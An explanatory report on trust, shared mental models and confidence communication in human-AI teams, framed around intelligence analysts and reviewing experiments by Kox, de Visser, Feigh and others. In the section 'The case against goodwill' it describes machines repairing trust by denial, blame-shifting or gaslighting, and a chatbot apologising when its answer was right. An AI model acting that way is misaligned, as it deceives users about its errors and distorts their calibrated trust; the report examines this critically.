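After the tool gives three right answers, the analyst trusts it too much, and dampening her trust would be justified. A note that the tool was trained on few images of snow-covered airfields would be enough. On the fourth use, snow hides part of a wing and the tool misidentifies a transport as a bomber. A colleague measures the wingspan and tells her about the error. Her trust drops slightly below the tool's true reliability, so a modest repair is justified, such as an explanation that snow caused the error.

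On the eighth use, the tool misses a bomber hidden under netting. If the analyst finds out, her trust falls to 70%, and trust repair would again be reasonable. If nobody finds out, she counts the failure as a success and her trust ends at 94%. Dampening is the right remedy in that second case, since de Visser and colleagues recommend it for mistakes that users have not noticed, but the tool cannot apply it because it has not detected the mistake either.

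Over many uses, her average trust under this rule settles at

$$T^{*} = \frac{p\,u}{p\,u + (1-p)\,d}$$

where $p$ is the tool's reliability, $u$ is the fraction by which a success moves her trust up and $d$ is the fraction by which a failure moves it down. If $u$ and $d$ are equal, she settles at 80%, which is calibrated. If goodwill halves the effect of each failure, she settles at 89%. She would reach 90% without any goodwill if she simply never heard about half of the failures.

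### When the machine also adjusts

de Visser, Momen and colleagues (2023), in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, argue that most earlier work tried either to make machines easier for people to understand or to make people easier for machines to read. They want both parties to adapt continuously, as people do when they notice a misunderstanding in conversation and fix it on the spot. They accordingly redefine trust as a process, in which an agent sets and updates its policy for dealing with another agent in risky situations.

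This short workshop paper reuses the 2020 diagram, in which both parties already had a trust stance, so it mostly changes the emphasis. In the analyst's case, the tool would also estimate how far to trust her. Its records might show that her corrections are usually right in the morning but often wrong at the end of a night shift, and it could then request a second opinion only on the late ones. Meanwhile, she would learn which of those requests are worth her time.

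Such a tool has to separate how reliable the analyst is from how much she trusts the tool. A 2020 example from de Visser and colleagues deals only with trust. In it, a robot arm inferred how much its human partner trusted it and moved a critical object only once that trust was high enough. Measuring trust without constantly interrupting people is difficult. The 2023 paper describes one possible way to do this, using electrical brain responses. In people watching an algorithm at work, these responses differed between reliable and unreliable algorithms.

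Neither paper resolves the risk, already raised by NGA's feedback loop, that the analyst and the tool will agree more often without becoming more accurate. If each adjusts to the other, an analyst who accepts a wrong label could come to trust the tool more, and the tool could rate her as more reliable.

### What a failure does to trust, and what an apology repairs

*Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025) brings together experiments from projects that the research organisation TNO carried out for the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Participants went on simulated military missions with a robot or drone that failed them partway through. The table gives average trust at each stage in three samples, combining participants who heard an apology with those who did not.

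| Participants | Failure | Before | After failure | After the repair stage | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 people, mostly students | Robot missed an enemy | 5.06 | 4.01 | 4.44 | 1 to 7 |
| 64 civilians | Drone missed a thief or a bomb | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 | 1 to 6 |
| 65 military personnel | Drone missed a thief or a bomb | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 | 1 to 6 |

One failure had a large effect in every sample, and trust recovered only part of the way.

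#### Regret and explanation

The 66 participants in the first sample crossed a video-game landscape with a four-legged robot that an experimenter secretly controlled. The robot's first warning was correct. It then reported no enemies, but an armed enemy appeared. Afterwards, the robot admitted to every participant that its advice had been wrong. Some participants also heard an apology ("I am really sorry"), some an explanation (the enemy was carrying an ally's weapon), some both and some neither.

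Kox concludes that expressing regret was crucial to repairing trust. Trust rose clearly only in the group that heard both regret and an explanation. The rise after regret alone was borderline (p = 0.056), and an explanation alone produced no significant recovery.

However, even before the robot apologised, the group that would hear both messages had lost more trust than the groups that would hear only one, although everyone had experienced the same events. A group that scores unusually low on one measurement tends to score closer to average on the next, with or without an apology. At the end, people who had heard neither message trusted the robot more than people who had heard both. Kox acknowledges that this makes the findings ambiguous. The experiment gives only weak evidence that regret helps.

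Expressing regret or giving an explanation also made no detectable difference to how willing participants said they were to follow the robot's advice. Their willingness averaged 5.85 out of 7 for the first piece of advice, 6.09 for the second and 4.43 for the third, which came after the failure and the repair message. An agency would learn little about reliance from the partial recovery in trust scores.

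#### Civilians and soldiers

The civilian and military participants watched videos of two house searches, each with a different drone scouting ahead. On the second floor, the drone reported that the way was clear, but the viewer then met a thief or a smoking explosive device. The drone blamed a faulty camera and apologised to half the participants for putting them in danger, but said nothing to the rest.

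Among civilians, trust rose by 0.80 points after the apology and by 0.34 after silence. This comparison can't separate the effect of regret from the effects of the explanation and of admitting the error. It is still better evidence than the first experiment, because the two groups did not differ significantly before the apology.

Among military personnel, the apology had no significant effect on the recovery of trust. Some of them told the researchers that soldiers commonly admit to having been wrong but rarely say "I am sorry". That explanation is plausible, but the two samples may not actually differ, because Kox analysed them separately, and a significant result in one and a non-significant result in the other do not establish a difference. The military sample was also entirely male. Agencies should therefore not assume that an apology that works on students will work on officers.

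The same experiment partly tested dampening, using numerical statements of certainty attached to the drone's advice. These statements reduced the fall in trust among civilians but had not lowered their trust beforehand, so this effect did not come from the reduced expectations that the model describes.

#### Surprises and deliberate choices

People can also lose trust in a machine when it does something sensible that they do not understand. In another of Kox's experiments, 82 people, mostly university students, learned a planned route and then followed a robot that departed from it. The robot told half of them that the river had dried up and opened a faster route, and gave the others no explanation. Straight after the detour, trust had held steady among those who heard the explanation and was 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than among those who did not. The explanation did not measurably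 increase workload.

The same participants were then randomly assigned to learn that the detour had succeeded or that it had failed. Trust was 1.6 points higher after success than after failure. Participants who had heard the robot's explanation still trusted it more than those who hadn't, but the difference had shrunk to 0.8 points. The robot spoke only to the group that heard the explanation, so speech itself could have raised trust. However, Kox notes that similar spoken updates had made no difference in the training mission, when the robot kept to the plan.

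Kox also compared how trust recovered after errors and after deliberate choices, in an experiment with 44 people. When a partner led participants into danger and explained that it had failed to detect the threat, the explanation restored their view of its ability, benevolence and integrity. When it explained that it had knowingly taken the faster but riskier route, only their view of its ability recovered. The results did not depend on whether the partner was a virtual human or a robot.

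Agencies make similar choices when they configure intelligence software. Suppose an agency sets the aircraft tool to report every possible bomber because a missed one would be disastrous. The resulting false alarms reflect the agency's priorities. An analyst who thinks the tool is broken may accept an explanation of the setting, or she may resent the agency for deciding to waste her time. Kox's result suggests that her trust would be harder to repair if she resents the agency.

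### Does trust start high and fall?

De Visser and colleagues say people often expect a great deal of a new machine, so they recommend dampening trust, especially at the start. Kox similarly describes users who begin with some faith in a machine and gradually replace it with experience. On this account, trust in a fallible tool should start high and then decline.

Trust may even fall too far. Kox cites research by Yang and colleagues in which failures lowered trust more than successes raised it. Under the invented rule above, if an analyst's trust moved twice as far after a failure as after a success, it would settle at 67% for a tool that is right 80% of the time.

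Trust can also grow despite errors, as it did in an early study of people working with unmanned vehicles that de Visser and colleagues describe in their 2023 paper. Participants' trust increased with experience even though the robot made many mistakes. Whether trust rises or falls may depend on how much people trust the machine at first and on which mistakes they notice.

A drone experiment summarised in the 2023 paper shows that people may learn little about a machine's reliability from experience alone (passive calibration). Participants supervised four drones that identified targets automatically, and they could check an image before accepting a drone's answer. In one version all four drones were always right, and in the other a single drone was right only 70% of the time. Participants who were told nothing about the drones' performance trusted all four about equally and checked them at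 similar rates, even when one was faulty.

Participants who received performance information trusted the faulty drone much less and checked it more. They also trusted the three perfect drones less than participants with only perfect drones trusted theirs. De Visser and colleagues call this the system-wide trust effect. In an intelligence agency, an analyst who learns that one tool on her platform mislabels aircraft might start rechecking a translation program that works correctly. She would waste time, but she would be safer than a colleague who didn't know that any of the tools was faulty.

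All these experiments are short compared with the period the model covers. Kox's online experiment used about five minutes of video, and the laboratory experiments followed each participant through one or two missions. Over several weeks, an analyst would also hear colleagues' stories, find her own ways of checking and get used to the tool's voice, and any of these could change her trust more than a single apology. Kox measured the recovery in trust moments after the message, so it may have faded by the next morning.

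### The case against goodwill

An analyst needs to know how often a tool is right, and her goodwill towards it doesn't measure that. In Kox's experiments, civilians placed more trust in a drone that apologised than in one that stayed silent, although both had the same record, so the extra trust came from the apology.

An explanation can at least help people with later cases, since someone who hears that the robot misjudged an enemy because of an ally's weapon knows to be careful in similar situations. "I am really sorry" gives no such help, yet regret seemed to do more than explanation to restore trust. In the river experiment, participants whose mission failed learned that the riverbed had not fully dried up, so the robot's explanation had been wrong. More troublingly, Kox found no sign that the explanation protected trust any less in that condition than when it proved right, though with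 about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

In their 2020 paper, de Visser and colleagues list 15 ways to repair trust, including denial, blaming someone else and "gas-lighting", which means stating that no error occurred. They do not recommend these methods, but a dishonest message can also raise trust. Kox cites work by Sebo and colleagues in which denial repaired trust better than an apology after a violation of integrity. She also notes that ChatGPT apologises when an answer does not satisfy the user. If the user was mistaken and the answer was right, such an apology misleads the user.

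De Visser and colleagues answer much of this. They aim for calibrated trust and pair repair with dampening so that trust can move in either direction. A repair message should also be in proportion to the violation. They assume that team members are sincere and benevolent, which rules out gaslighting. The invented rule suggests a further defence of goodwill, which is that it could offset an overreaction to failures. If an analyst overreacts and her trust settles at 67% when 80% is warranted, goodwill that halves her reaction to failures brings it to exactly 80%. If she already reacts in proportion, the same goodwill would push her trust up to 89%.

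This defence works only if somebody knows the tool's true reliability and how strongly the analyst reacts. In the model, the machine has to judge both, but it is least able to do so when it matters most, since software that confidently labels a plywood decoy as a bomber has not detected an error to warn about. An agency could instead test the tool on images with known answers and use the results to set its messages, but it could then also show the analyst the error rate for that type of image. An apology would add little to such a performance history, which De Visser and colleagues include among their methods for making machines more transparent.

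De Visser and colleagues predict that goodwill will reduce a team's need for formal agreements, which creates another difficulty. If a team drops formal checks as goodwill grows, it will find fewer of the machine's errors. It will count the errors it misses as successes, so goodwill will grow again and the team will drop more checks. An intelligence agency could prevent this by fixing the number of checks in advance, regardless of goodwill, but it would then lose one of the efficiencies that de Visser and colleagues expect goodwill to bring.

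### The untested parts

Kox's experiments bear mainly on the propositions about repair, transparency and explanation. They show that messages can raise trust or keep it from falling. But according to the propositions on transparency and explanation, these methods *calibrate* trust, which is a stronger claim. An experiment that measures only the level of trust cannot test that claim, because a participant who scores 4.44 on a seven-point scale could be trusting the robot too much or too little.

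These experiments do not test the central claim about relationship equity, that goodwill built up earlier softens a later failure, because everyone in a given experiment had roughly the same history with the machine before it failed. The support de Visser and colleagues offer for the claim comes mostly from research on couples and human teams. Kox also leaves open whether an apology keeps working when a machine repeats it, which matters for any tool that fails twice in ten uses.

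In 2020, de Visser and colleagues acknowledged that they had deliberately left the measurement of trust unspecified. They called for a computational model that could predict trust violations, for software that could reason about trust, and for field exercises with the people who would use it. Mutual trust also raises the question of whether a machine's estimate of its human partner improves their joint decisions.

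An agency could test the cushioning claim by giving two randomly chosen groups of analysts the same tool with the same answers, but adding friendly exchanges and apologies for only one group. After several weeks, it would plant wrong answers to questions whose correct answers it knew. If the group with the friendly tool trusted it more and caught as many of the errors, goodwill would have done no harm. If that group caught fewer, the agency would have reason to remove the apologies.

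## What analysts and machines know about each other

Two analysts can trust a tool equally but use it differently. One knows that the aircraft-recognition software mislabels transports when snow covers the airfield, so she checks its labels on those images and accepts the rest. The other knows only that the software is right about 80% of the time, so he can't tell which labels to check. Psychologists would say that the first analyst has a better *mental model* of the software.

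### The task and the team

In *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, Andrews and colleagues define a mental model as a lasting knowledge structure that a person uses to describe, explain and predict part of the world. Mental models are simplifications, and a wrong one can still be useful. The review repeats Donald Norman's example of people who press a calculator's "clear" key many more times than necessary. Because this always works, they never learn that one press is enough.

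A mental model also differs from awareness of the current situation. An analyst knows from her mental model that a squadron normally parks on the northern apron. When she sees that the apron is empty this morning, she is aware of the current situation, but she finds it odd only because of her model.

Converse, Cannon-Bowers and Salas applied the idea to teams in 1993. They proposed that teammates with similar models can predict what the others will do and need, and so coordinate better. Later researchers usually distinguish between a *task model* and a *team model*. The task model covers the work itself, such as how to tell a bomber from a transport and what to do when the image is unclear. The team model covers the teammates, including their abilities, habits and roles. For example, an analyst's team model would include the belief that the software struggles with snow.

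People join a team with different mental models and bring them closer together through training, practice and conversation. Arguing through differences seems to help. Andrews and colleagues cite a study by Van den Bossche and colleagues in which the models of teams that did this became more similar, while building on each other's ideas was not linked to greater similarity. Existing wrong models are hard to correct, and shared models fade without regular joint training.

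Something similar seems to happen when some teammates are machines. *Let's Think Together!* compared all-human teams of three with teams that had one or two AI members in a simulated emergency response. Both kinds of team built a shared understanding by communicating repeatedly, but stating goals explicitly and talking about actions were particularly useful in the mixed teams. An analyst's human colleague may work out that the minister cares about bombers and not transports, but the analyst would probably have to tell the software.

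### Agreeing and being right

Researchers cannot observe a mental model directly, so they infer it from interviews, questionnaires, recorded behaviour or diagrams in which people link the main concepts of their work. These methods reveal only what the researcher thought to ask about, and being asked can change a person's view. For example, an analyst who has to rate her software's trustworthiness may become more sceptical of it.

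Andrews and colleagues describe six ways to score a team's models, drawn mainly from work by Nancy Cooke:

- *Similarity* is the share of questions that teammates answer identically.
- *Accuracy* is the share they answer correctly, averaged over the team.
- *Heterogeneous accuracy* counts only questions about each member's own role.
- *Inter-positional accuracy* counts only questions about the other members' roles.
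- *Knowledge distribution* is the extent to which at least one member knows each important fact.
- *Perceived mutual understanding* is how similar the members believe their knowledge to be.

In a field study of 71 military combat teams, Lim and Klein found that teams performed better when their members had similar mental models of the task and of each other, and also when those models were accurate. Some researchers, however, define a shared mental model by similarity alone. Cooke objects that teammates with similar knowledge "could all be wrong".

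Suppose the neighbouring state buys a new transport whose tail looks like a bomber's. The analyst's recognition manual and the software's training images both predate it. On a test with six familiar aircraft and four of the new transports, she and the software both identify the familiar aircraft correctly but call every new transport a bomber. Their similarity is 100% and their accuracy is 60%. A colleague who has seen the new transport recognises all four but misidentifies one familiar aircraft. He agrees with the software only 50% of the time but is right 90% of the time. A researcher who scored only similarity would rate the analyst's pairing with the software above her colleague's.

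This also affects how much agreement should reassure anyone. Take an analyst who is right 70% of the time and software that is right 80% of the time, with two possible labels. If their errors are independent, they agree in 62% of cases, and the label they agree on is usually right:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2} \approx 90\%$$

Now suppose she learned from the same images as the software, so that everything that fools the software also fools her. They agree in 90% of cases, but the agreed label is right less often:

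$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.70}{0.70 + 0.20} \approx 78\%$$

Agreement between the analyst and the software is weaker evidence than before, although each is as accurate as it was. A minister who hears that "the analyst and the software both identified a bomber" cannot know which situation applies.

Measures of perceived mutual understanding may also partly reflect whether people like the machine. *Modeling Perceived Information Needs in Human-AI Teams* found that an AI's design affected participants' sense of shared understanding largely by changing how they felt about the AI as a teammate.

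### How software can model its user

An image classifier has a task model in a loose sense, because its training links shapes to labels. It normally has no team model, so it infers nothing about the person reading the labels. To add one, designers have to build a component that estimates what the user knows, wants or can cope with and adjusts the output accordingly.

Andrews and colleagues review several methods for estimating a person's workload, beliefs and goals. Software can estimate workload from a trivial side task, such as pressing a button at intervals, which people do worse as their main work gets harder. It can estimate beliefs by tracking what a person has been able to see. *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (2023) applies this idea to a simulated search and rescue mission, so that software can step in when teammates' beliefs differ. A third method,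 inverse reinforcement learning, infers the goal that would best explain a person's choices.

Habits may be easier to infer. In *Towards Shared Mental Models in Human-AI Teams*, Walsh and Feigh (2023) of the Georgia Institute of Technology used people's behaviour in a map task to classify them as "analytic" or as relying on shortcuts. The classifier matched the study's labels about 92% of the time with a map of Chicago and 81% with a map of Houston. Those labels came from another statistical analysis of the participants' decisions, so the figures do not show how well the classifier captured what people were thinking.

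The comparison with human teams is imperfect because human teammates adjust to each other, while much of a program's behaviour is fixed. The analyst's expectations about that fixed behaviour are either correct or incorrect, and only she can adjust. The accuracy of her mental model therefore matters more here than its similarity to the program's model.

Researchers have also measured the humans' models more than the machines'. When Andrews and colleagues wrote their 2022 review, they knew of no study that had measured the models of both the human and AI members of a team. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), another review, notes that researchers in one study of mixed teams could not evaluate the machines' models. Language models can now answer a questionnaire fluently, but their answers count as a measurement only if they predict what the software does. A program might describe itself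 as unreliable in snow and still label every snow-covered aircraft with high confidence.

The 2022 review found no study that established a quantitative link between shared models and better performance in human-AI teams. Feigh, a co-author of the review, and her colleagues at Georgia Tech looked for that link.

### Who needs to understand whom?

Walsh and Feigh had participants make 12 decisions on a city map with an AI's help. They varied how much the participants understood about the task and the AI, and whether the AI took account of the participant. A quiz after the instructions checked what the participants had understood. Five groups covered these combinations:

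| Participant's model of the task | Participant's model of the AI | AI's model of the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | Yes |
| Incomplete | Complete | Yes |
| Incomplete | Complete | No |
| Incomplete | Incomplete | Yes |
| Incomplete | Incomplete | No |

Participants' own understanding had the largest effect on their scores. Compared with people who had complete models of the task and the AI, those with an incomplete task model scored 12.8% lower, and those who also had an incomplete model of the AI scored 22.2% lower. Scores were about 5% higher when the AI had a model of its user, but the difference was not statistically significant. Such an AI did save people about 8 seconds and 5 mouse clicks per decision.

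People who understood an AI that had no model of them compensated by working longer. People did worse in the reverse arrangement, where the AI had a model of them but they did not understand it. They put in less effort than the other groups and scored significantly lower than people in the two-way arrangement. An agency that buys software tailored to its analysts' habits should be wary of this combination, because the work may feel easy to analysts who don't know what the software is doing.

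In her dissertation, *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, Walsh (2023) concludes that shared mental models improve accuracy and speed, and that the effects are mixed when only the person or only the AI has a model of the other. The conclusion about the participants' understanding of the AI seems sound, although the slides describe the findings as preliminary. The conclusion about the AI's understanding of the participants is harder to interpret, because the AI "with a model of the user" aimed for the best team score, whereas the other version aimed for the best score on its own criteria. Advice aimed at the right goal would save people time even if the software represented nothing else about them.

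### When two advisers conflict

An analyst may work with more than one tool, and those tools may feed into one another. In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, Narayanan and Feigh (2025) put one person in charge of two AI agents. The 80 participants, recruited online in the United States, managed disaster relief in a storm-struck city. One agent suggested where to put food and the other where to put a generator. Each agent also supplied a map that combined flooding with no-go areas, and its suggestions were right half the time.

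For half the participants, the two agents always supplied the same map, which was wrong in 6 of the 12 rounds. For the other half, the agents' maps conflicted, and one of them was wrong in 6 rounds. In each half, Narayanan and Feigh gave 20 people a team model by explaining how the agents processed information and how this affected the maps. The other 20 received no such explanation.

When the agents agreed, the explanation made no difference to the quality of decisions (p = 0.84). Participants could do little about a wrong map because they had no access to the correct one. When the agents conflicted, people who had not received the explanation made better decisions (p < 0.01), but took longer and looked at more information. Narayanan and Feigh suggest that the conflict made these participants wary, while the explanation gave the others an "illusion of understanding".

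Narayanan and Feigh still favour team models. Participants who had the explanation worked faster and accepted more of the agents' suggestions. Their reliance was no less appropriate than other participants', which Narayanan and Feigh take as a sign that the explanation did not cause over-reliance. That inference is weak when only half the advice is right, because someone who accepts 20 percentage points more of both the right and the wrong suggestions gets the same score for appropriate reliance as before. The measure would therefore not detect a general increase in compliance, and the lower-quality decisions suggest that there may have been one.

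Narayanan and Feigh also argue that the group given explanations was catching up. Its scores rose significantly over the 12 rounds, by about 1.0 per round, while the scores of the group without explanations rose by about 0.6, which was not significant. Both estimates have a margin of 0.4 either way, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Narayanan and Feigh call for longer trials.

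A short briefing on a tool's weaknesses may make intelligence analysts feel that they have dealt with those weaknesses. This concern is based on a result from members of the public in a session of about an hour, and trained analysts may respond differently.

### Learning where a machine fails

The most useful part of a team model is knowing the machine's *error boundary*, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) cites earlier work in which teams tended to do better when people perceived their AI more accurately.

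Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tested whether background information helps people find the boundary. Participants played a spacecraft commander orbiting Mars who had to approve or abort a probe's landing. They studied six charts of the proposed flight path, made a first judgement, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. Some participants started with the charts. Others first saw the satellite positions, the dust storms and the angle of entry, and some of this second group also had to answer questions about that information.

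The experiment had two phases, each with 90 online participants. The AI was always right in one phase. In the other, it was right 60% of the time and failed in a particular kind of weather that participants were not told about. With the reliable AI, final agreement averaged about 90% whether or not people had seen the background information, because those without it tended to switch to the AI's correct answer.

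Srivastava and colleagues treat 60% agreement as ideal for the unreliable AI, which is right 60% of the time. On its own this is a poor target, since a person who agreed with 60% of the advice at random would be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Measuring agreement separately for right and wrong advice is more informative. As people received more background information, their agreement with wrong advice fell towards 40% (p = 0.0006) and their agreement with right advice rose towards 100%. If both rates reached those values, people using this AI would be right 84% of the time.

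Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the background information helped people discern the error boundary, but it may only have helped them judge conditions on Mars. A commander who can see a dust storm over the landing site has a good reason to abort the landing, whatever she believes about the AI. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers didn't ask participants when they expected the AI to fail. The difference hardly matters for the immediate decision, since a wrong recommendation does no harm if the commander rejects it for either reason, but it matters if she later has to decide which recommendations to check.

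According to the abstract, the technique also calibrated people's trust. But background information changed their reliance on the AI without significantly affecting how much they said they trusted its capabilities (p = 0.48), and it made the task more demanding.

People who notice a machine's errors may still remember them only roughly. In another experiment, Walsh and Feigh asked non-experts to rate how well an AI had performed. The ratings were accurate on average, but participants tended to sort performance into a few bins instead of using the whole scale, and they were most accurate when the AI had met all of the criteria or none. An analyst who does the same with the aircraft software may remember it as "good" and forget the detail about snow. *Navigating AI Errors*, a July 2026 conference paper, notes that little research has compared how different patterns of AI error affect the people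 who work with AI.

#### What an update does to that knowledge

Suppose the aircraft software is wrong on every snow-covered image, which make up 20% of the total, and right on all the others. The analyst knows this. She judges the snow images herself, gets 70% of them right and accepts every other label, so her overall accuracy is 94%:

$$0.80 + 0.20 \times 0.70 = 0.94$$

An update then cures the problem with snow but introduces errors on aircraft under netting, which appear in 10% of images, none of them snowy. The software is now right 90% of the time instead of 80%. If nobody tells the analyst, she goes on judging the snow images herself and accepting everything else:

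$$0.70 + 0.20 \times 0.70 = 0.84$$

The software's accuracy has risen by ten percentage points, but hers has fallen by ten points. She would be more accurate if she accepted every label (90%), and more accurate still if she learned the new boundary and judged only the images with netting (97%). An agency that compared only the accuracy of the two software versions would approve the update.

This conflict is called the performance/compatibility trade-off in the literature reviewed in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025). We don't know how long analysts would keep using outdated knowledge. Srivastava and colleagues could not measure this because they gave each participant only one version of the AI. According to Andrews and colleagues, researchers also disagree about whether mental models change gradually or only when a new one replaces the old. If the second view is right, an analyst could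 see several correct labels in snow and dismiss them as luck until someone explained the update to her.

#### Language models

The advisers in the Mars and disaster-relief experiments followed scripts, so these studies provide only indirect evidence about language models, whose error boundaries are probably harder to learn. (The control marked "GenAI" in the disaster-relief task referred to the agent that placed the generator, not to generative AI.) An analyst can see snow in an image before she reads the label, but when she asks a language model to summarise an informant's report, she cannot tell from the request whether the summary will leave out the informant's doubts. The model may also give a different answer when she rewords the question, so a single failure or success may not predict how it will do next time.

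### Is the machine a teammate?

Researchers in this field often call the machine a teammate, but some think the word does harm. The National Academies report summarises Ben Shneiderman's case against it. He asks whether designers can deliver the perfect teammate it implies, or whether the word will mislead and disappoint users. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves a person's goals and the person stays in control.

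The committee behind the report accepts that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of what a good teammate must do. It values the word "teammate" because it gives designers a standard to aim at. It also notes that military teams have long included animals. Dogs and drones worked alongside people in the response to the 2021 apartment building collapse in Surfside, Florida, and a dog does not have to search the way a human would. The committee does not think that calling a machine a teammate implies it has the same abilities, responsibilities or authority as a person.

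The two sides are partly answering different questions. The committee defends a definition that researchers and designers can use, whereas Shneiderman predicts how the word will affect users who never read the definition. Andrews and colleagues cite research that gives his concern some support, in which giving an agent a humanlike avatar led people to expect humanlike behaviour from it. But that research concerns appearance, and calling a plain program a teammate may not have the same effect.

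One experiment points to too little cooperation rather than too much trust. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams with an "AI" member performed worse than all-human teams, and the gap grew as the task became harder, even though a human expert was secretly controlling the "AI". The paper attributes some of the gap to the AI's limited ability to adapt to its teammates' communication. This explanation is odd because the "AI" was a person, unless the set-up restricted how that person could respond. The experiment compared an AI teammate with a human one, so testing Shneiderman's prediction would require a different study, in which researchers describe the same software as a teammate to some people and as a tool to others.

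The word "team" also covers very different arrangements. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) classifies published studies by features such as the team's make-up, how much its members depend on one another and how long it lasts. The teams range from pairs formed for a single game to long-term teams in education and office work.

Narayanan and Feigh doubt that most human-AI pairs should be called teams, because teammates have different roles and depend on each other, while the pairs in most experiments do the same job side by side. By that standard, software that labels an aircraft the analyst is also examining provides a second opinion. Software that selects which images she opens is closer to a teammate, because it has its own role and she depends on it.

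## How machine confidence reaches analysts and decision-makers

Aircraft-recognition software usually attaches a number to its label, such as "bomber, 90%". An analyst might weigh that number against other evidence and write that a neighbouring country has "very likely" moved a bomber unit forward. A minister who reads the report sees only "very likely" and has to decide what it means. The uncertainty in the original label can shrink, grow or disappear at each step.

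### The score, the event and the evidence

The number on the screen is the *model's score*. An image classifier typically computes a raw value $z_i$ for each label it knows, then turns these values into shares that add up to 1:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A score of 0.90 for "bomber" means the raw value for that label was well above the others. The formula does not ensure that 90% of such labels are right. If the software has only the labels "bomber" and "transport", it must divide 100% between them even when the image shows a plywood decoy.

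The *probability of the event* is the chance that something is true given all the evidence, including evidence the software never received. The event in the minister's report is also usually different from the one the software scored. The software scored the claim that this object is a bomber, but the minister wants to know whether the neighbour has moved a bomber unit.

*Analytic confidence* is how well the evidence supports the assessment. Suppose an agency has tested the software on hundreds of similar images and found it right 70% of the time. The analyst can then put the chance of a bomber at 70% and have high confidence in that figure. If the only test used another country's aircraft, 70% may still be her best estimate, but her analytic confidence should be low. The minister might act on the 70% if her confidence is high, but order another satellite pass if it is low.

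### When 90% means 70%

A model has good *statistical calibration* if its scores match how often it is right. For every score $s$,

$$P(\text{label correct} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

Calibrated trust, by contrast, is a property of the person using the software. An analyst can have calibrated trust in badly calibrated software if she knows how far off its scores are.

Suppose an agency runs the software on images with known answers and collects 100 identifications marked 90% certain. Calibrated software would get about 90 of them right, but this software gets 70. Bad luck can't explain the gap, because calibrated software's score would typically vary by only about 3 either way. If an analyst checked just ten such identifications and found seven correct, that would hardly prove anything was wrong, because calibrated software gets seven or fewer out of ten right about 7% of the time.

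If she takes the score at face value, she will expect 10 wrong labels in every 100 but pass on 30. Her mistake grows when a judgement depends on several labels. If the software marks three aircraft as bombers and its errors are independent, she will put the chance that all three are bombers at 73% (0.9³), when it is 34% (0.7³).

She will also check too little. If a wrong report does five times as much harm as the time lost to a check, and a check always finds the error, then checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 20%. The score implies a 10% chance, so she skips the check, although the true chance is 30%. If she identifies such aircraft correctly 80% of the time on her own, she will also defer to software that is less accurate than she is.

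An agency can correct the scores by testing the software and displaying 70% instead of 90% if labels marked 90% prove right only 70% of the time. The correction holds only while new images resemble the test images. Suppose that half the aircraft in the test were bombers and half were transports, and that after correction, "bomber" labels marked 90% were right 90% of the time. The software must then have given that label and score to bombers nine times as often as to transports. At an airfield with nine transports for every bomber, it would give them to about as many transports as bombers, so the label would be right only half the time.

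Machine-learning models can also get worse over time as new data come to differ from the training data. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which this happened in 91% of cases. It also describes a feedback loop in which a biased model influences what an agency collects next. The new data share the bias, and the model then assigns higher scores to its predictions.

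Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. Software that marks each of 100 labels 70% certain, and gets 70 right, is calibrated but doesn't help the analyst choose which labels to check. Software that marks half of them 50% and the other half 90%, and is right at those rates, also gets 70 right, but the analyst can focus on the 50 doubtful labels, which contain 25 of the 30 errors. Researchers call this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones *discrimination*.

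### How people read scores and hedges

An analyst with accurate scores still has to use them well. The experiments described here tested members of the public, not analysts.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had people predict strangers' incomes with a model's help. Showing the model's confidence made participants rely on the model more when it was likely to be right and less when it was not, but their decisions became no more accurate. A low score gave them reason to doubt the model, but they needed knowledge of their own to find a better answer. A low score is more useful to an analyst who has other evidence to draw on, such as a measurement of an aircraft's wingspan, than it was to these participants.

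Language models more often express doubt in words. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine hedged in the first person, participants agreed with it less and answered more accurately. This was apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This may matter for tools that draft intelligence reports, because these are normally written impersonally.

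Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Users normally don't see these probabilities. People who read the model's default explanations overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

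Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence brought people's confidence closer to the model's and made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So the model had useful information about its own uncertainty that its ordinary prose did not convey. The models in the study are several generations old, and the size of the gap between people's confidence and the model's may have changed.

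A hedge helps only if it appears mostly on wrong answers. An analyst might receive 100 machine summaries of informants' reports, 30 of which contain a serious error, and check only the 30 that are hedged. If 20 of the hedged summaries are wrong, she misses 10 errors. If the software hedges at random, she catches about 9 errors and misses about 21 for the same amount of work. A tool that hedges everything would make her more cautious but wouldn't help her choose which summaries to check.

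Displayed certainty can also change how much people trust a machine without improving their judgement, and Kox's drone experiment measured only trust.

#### What analysts say they need

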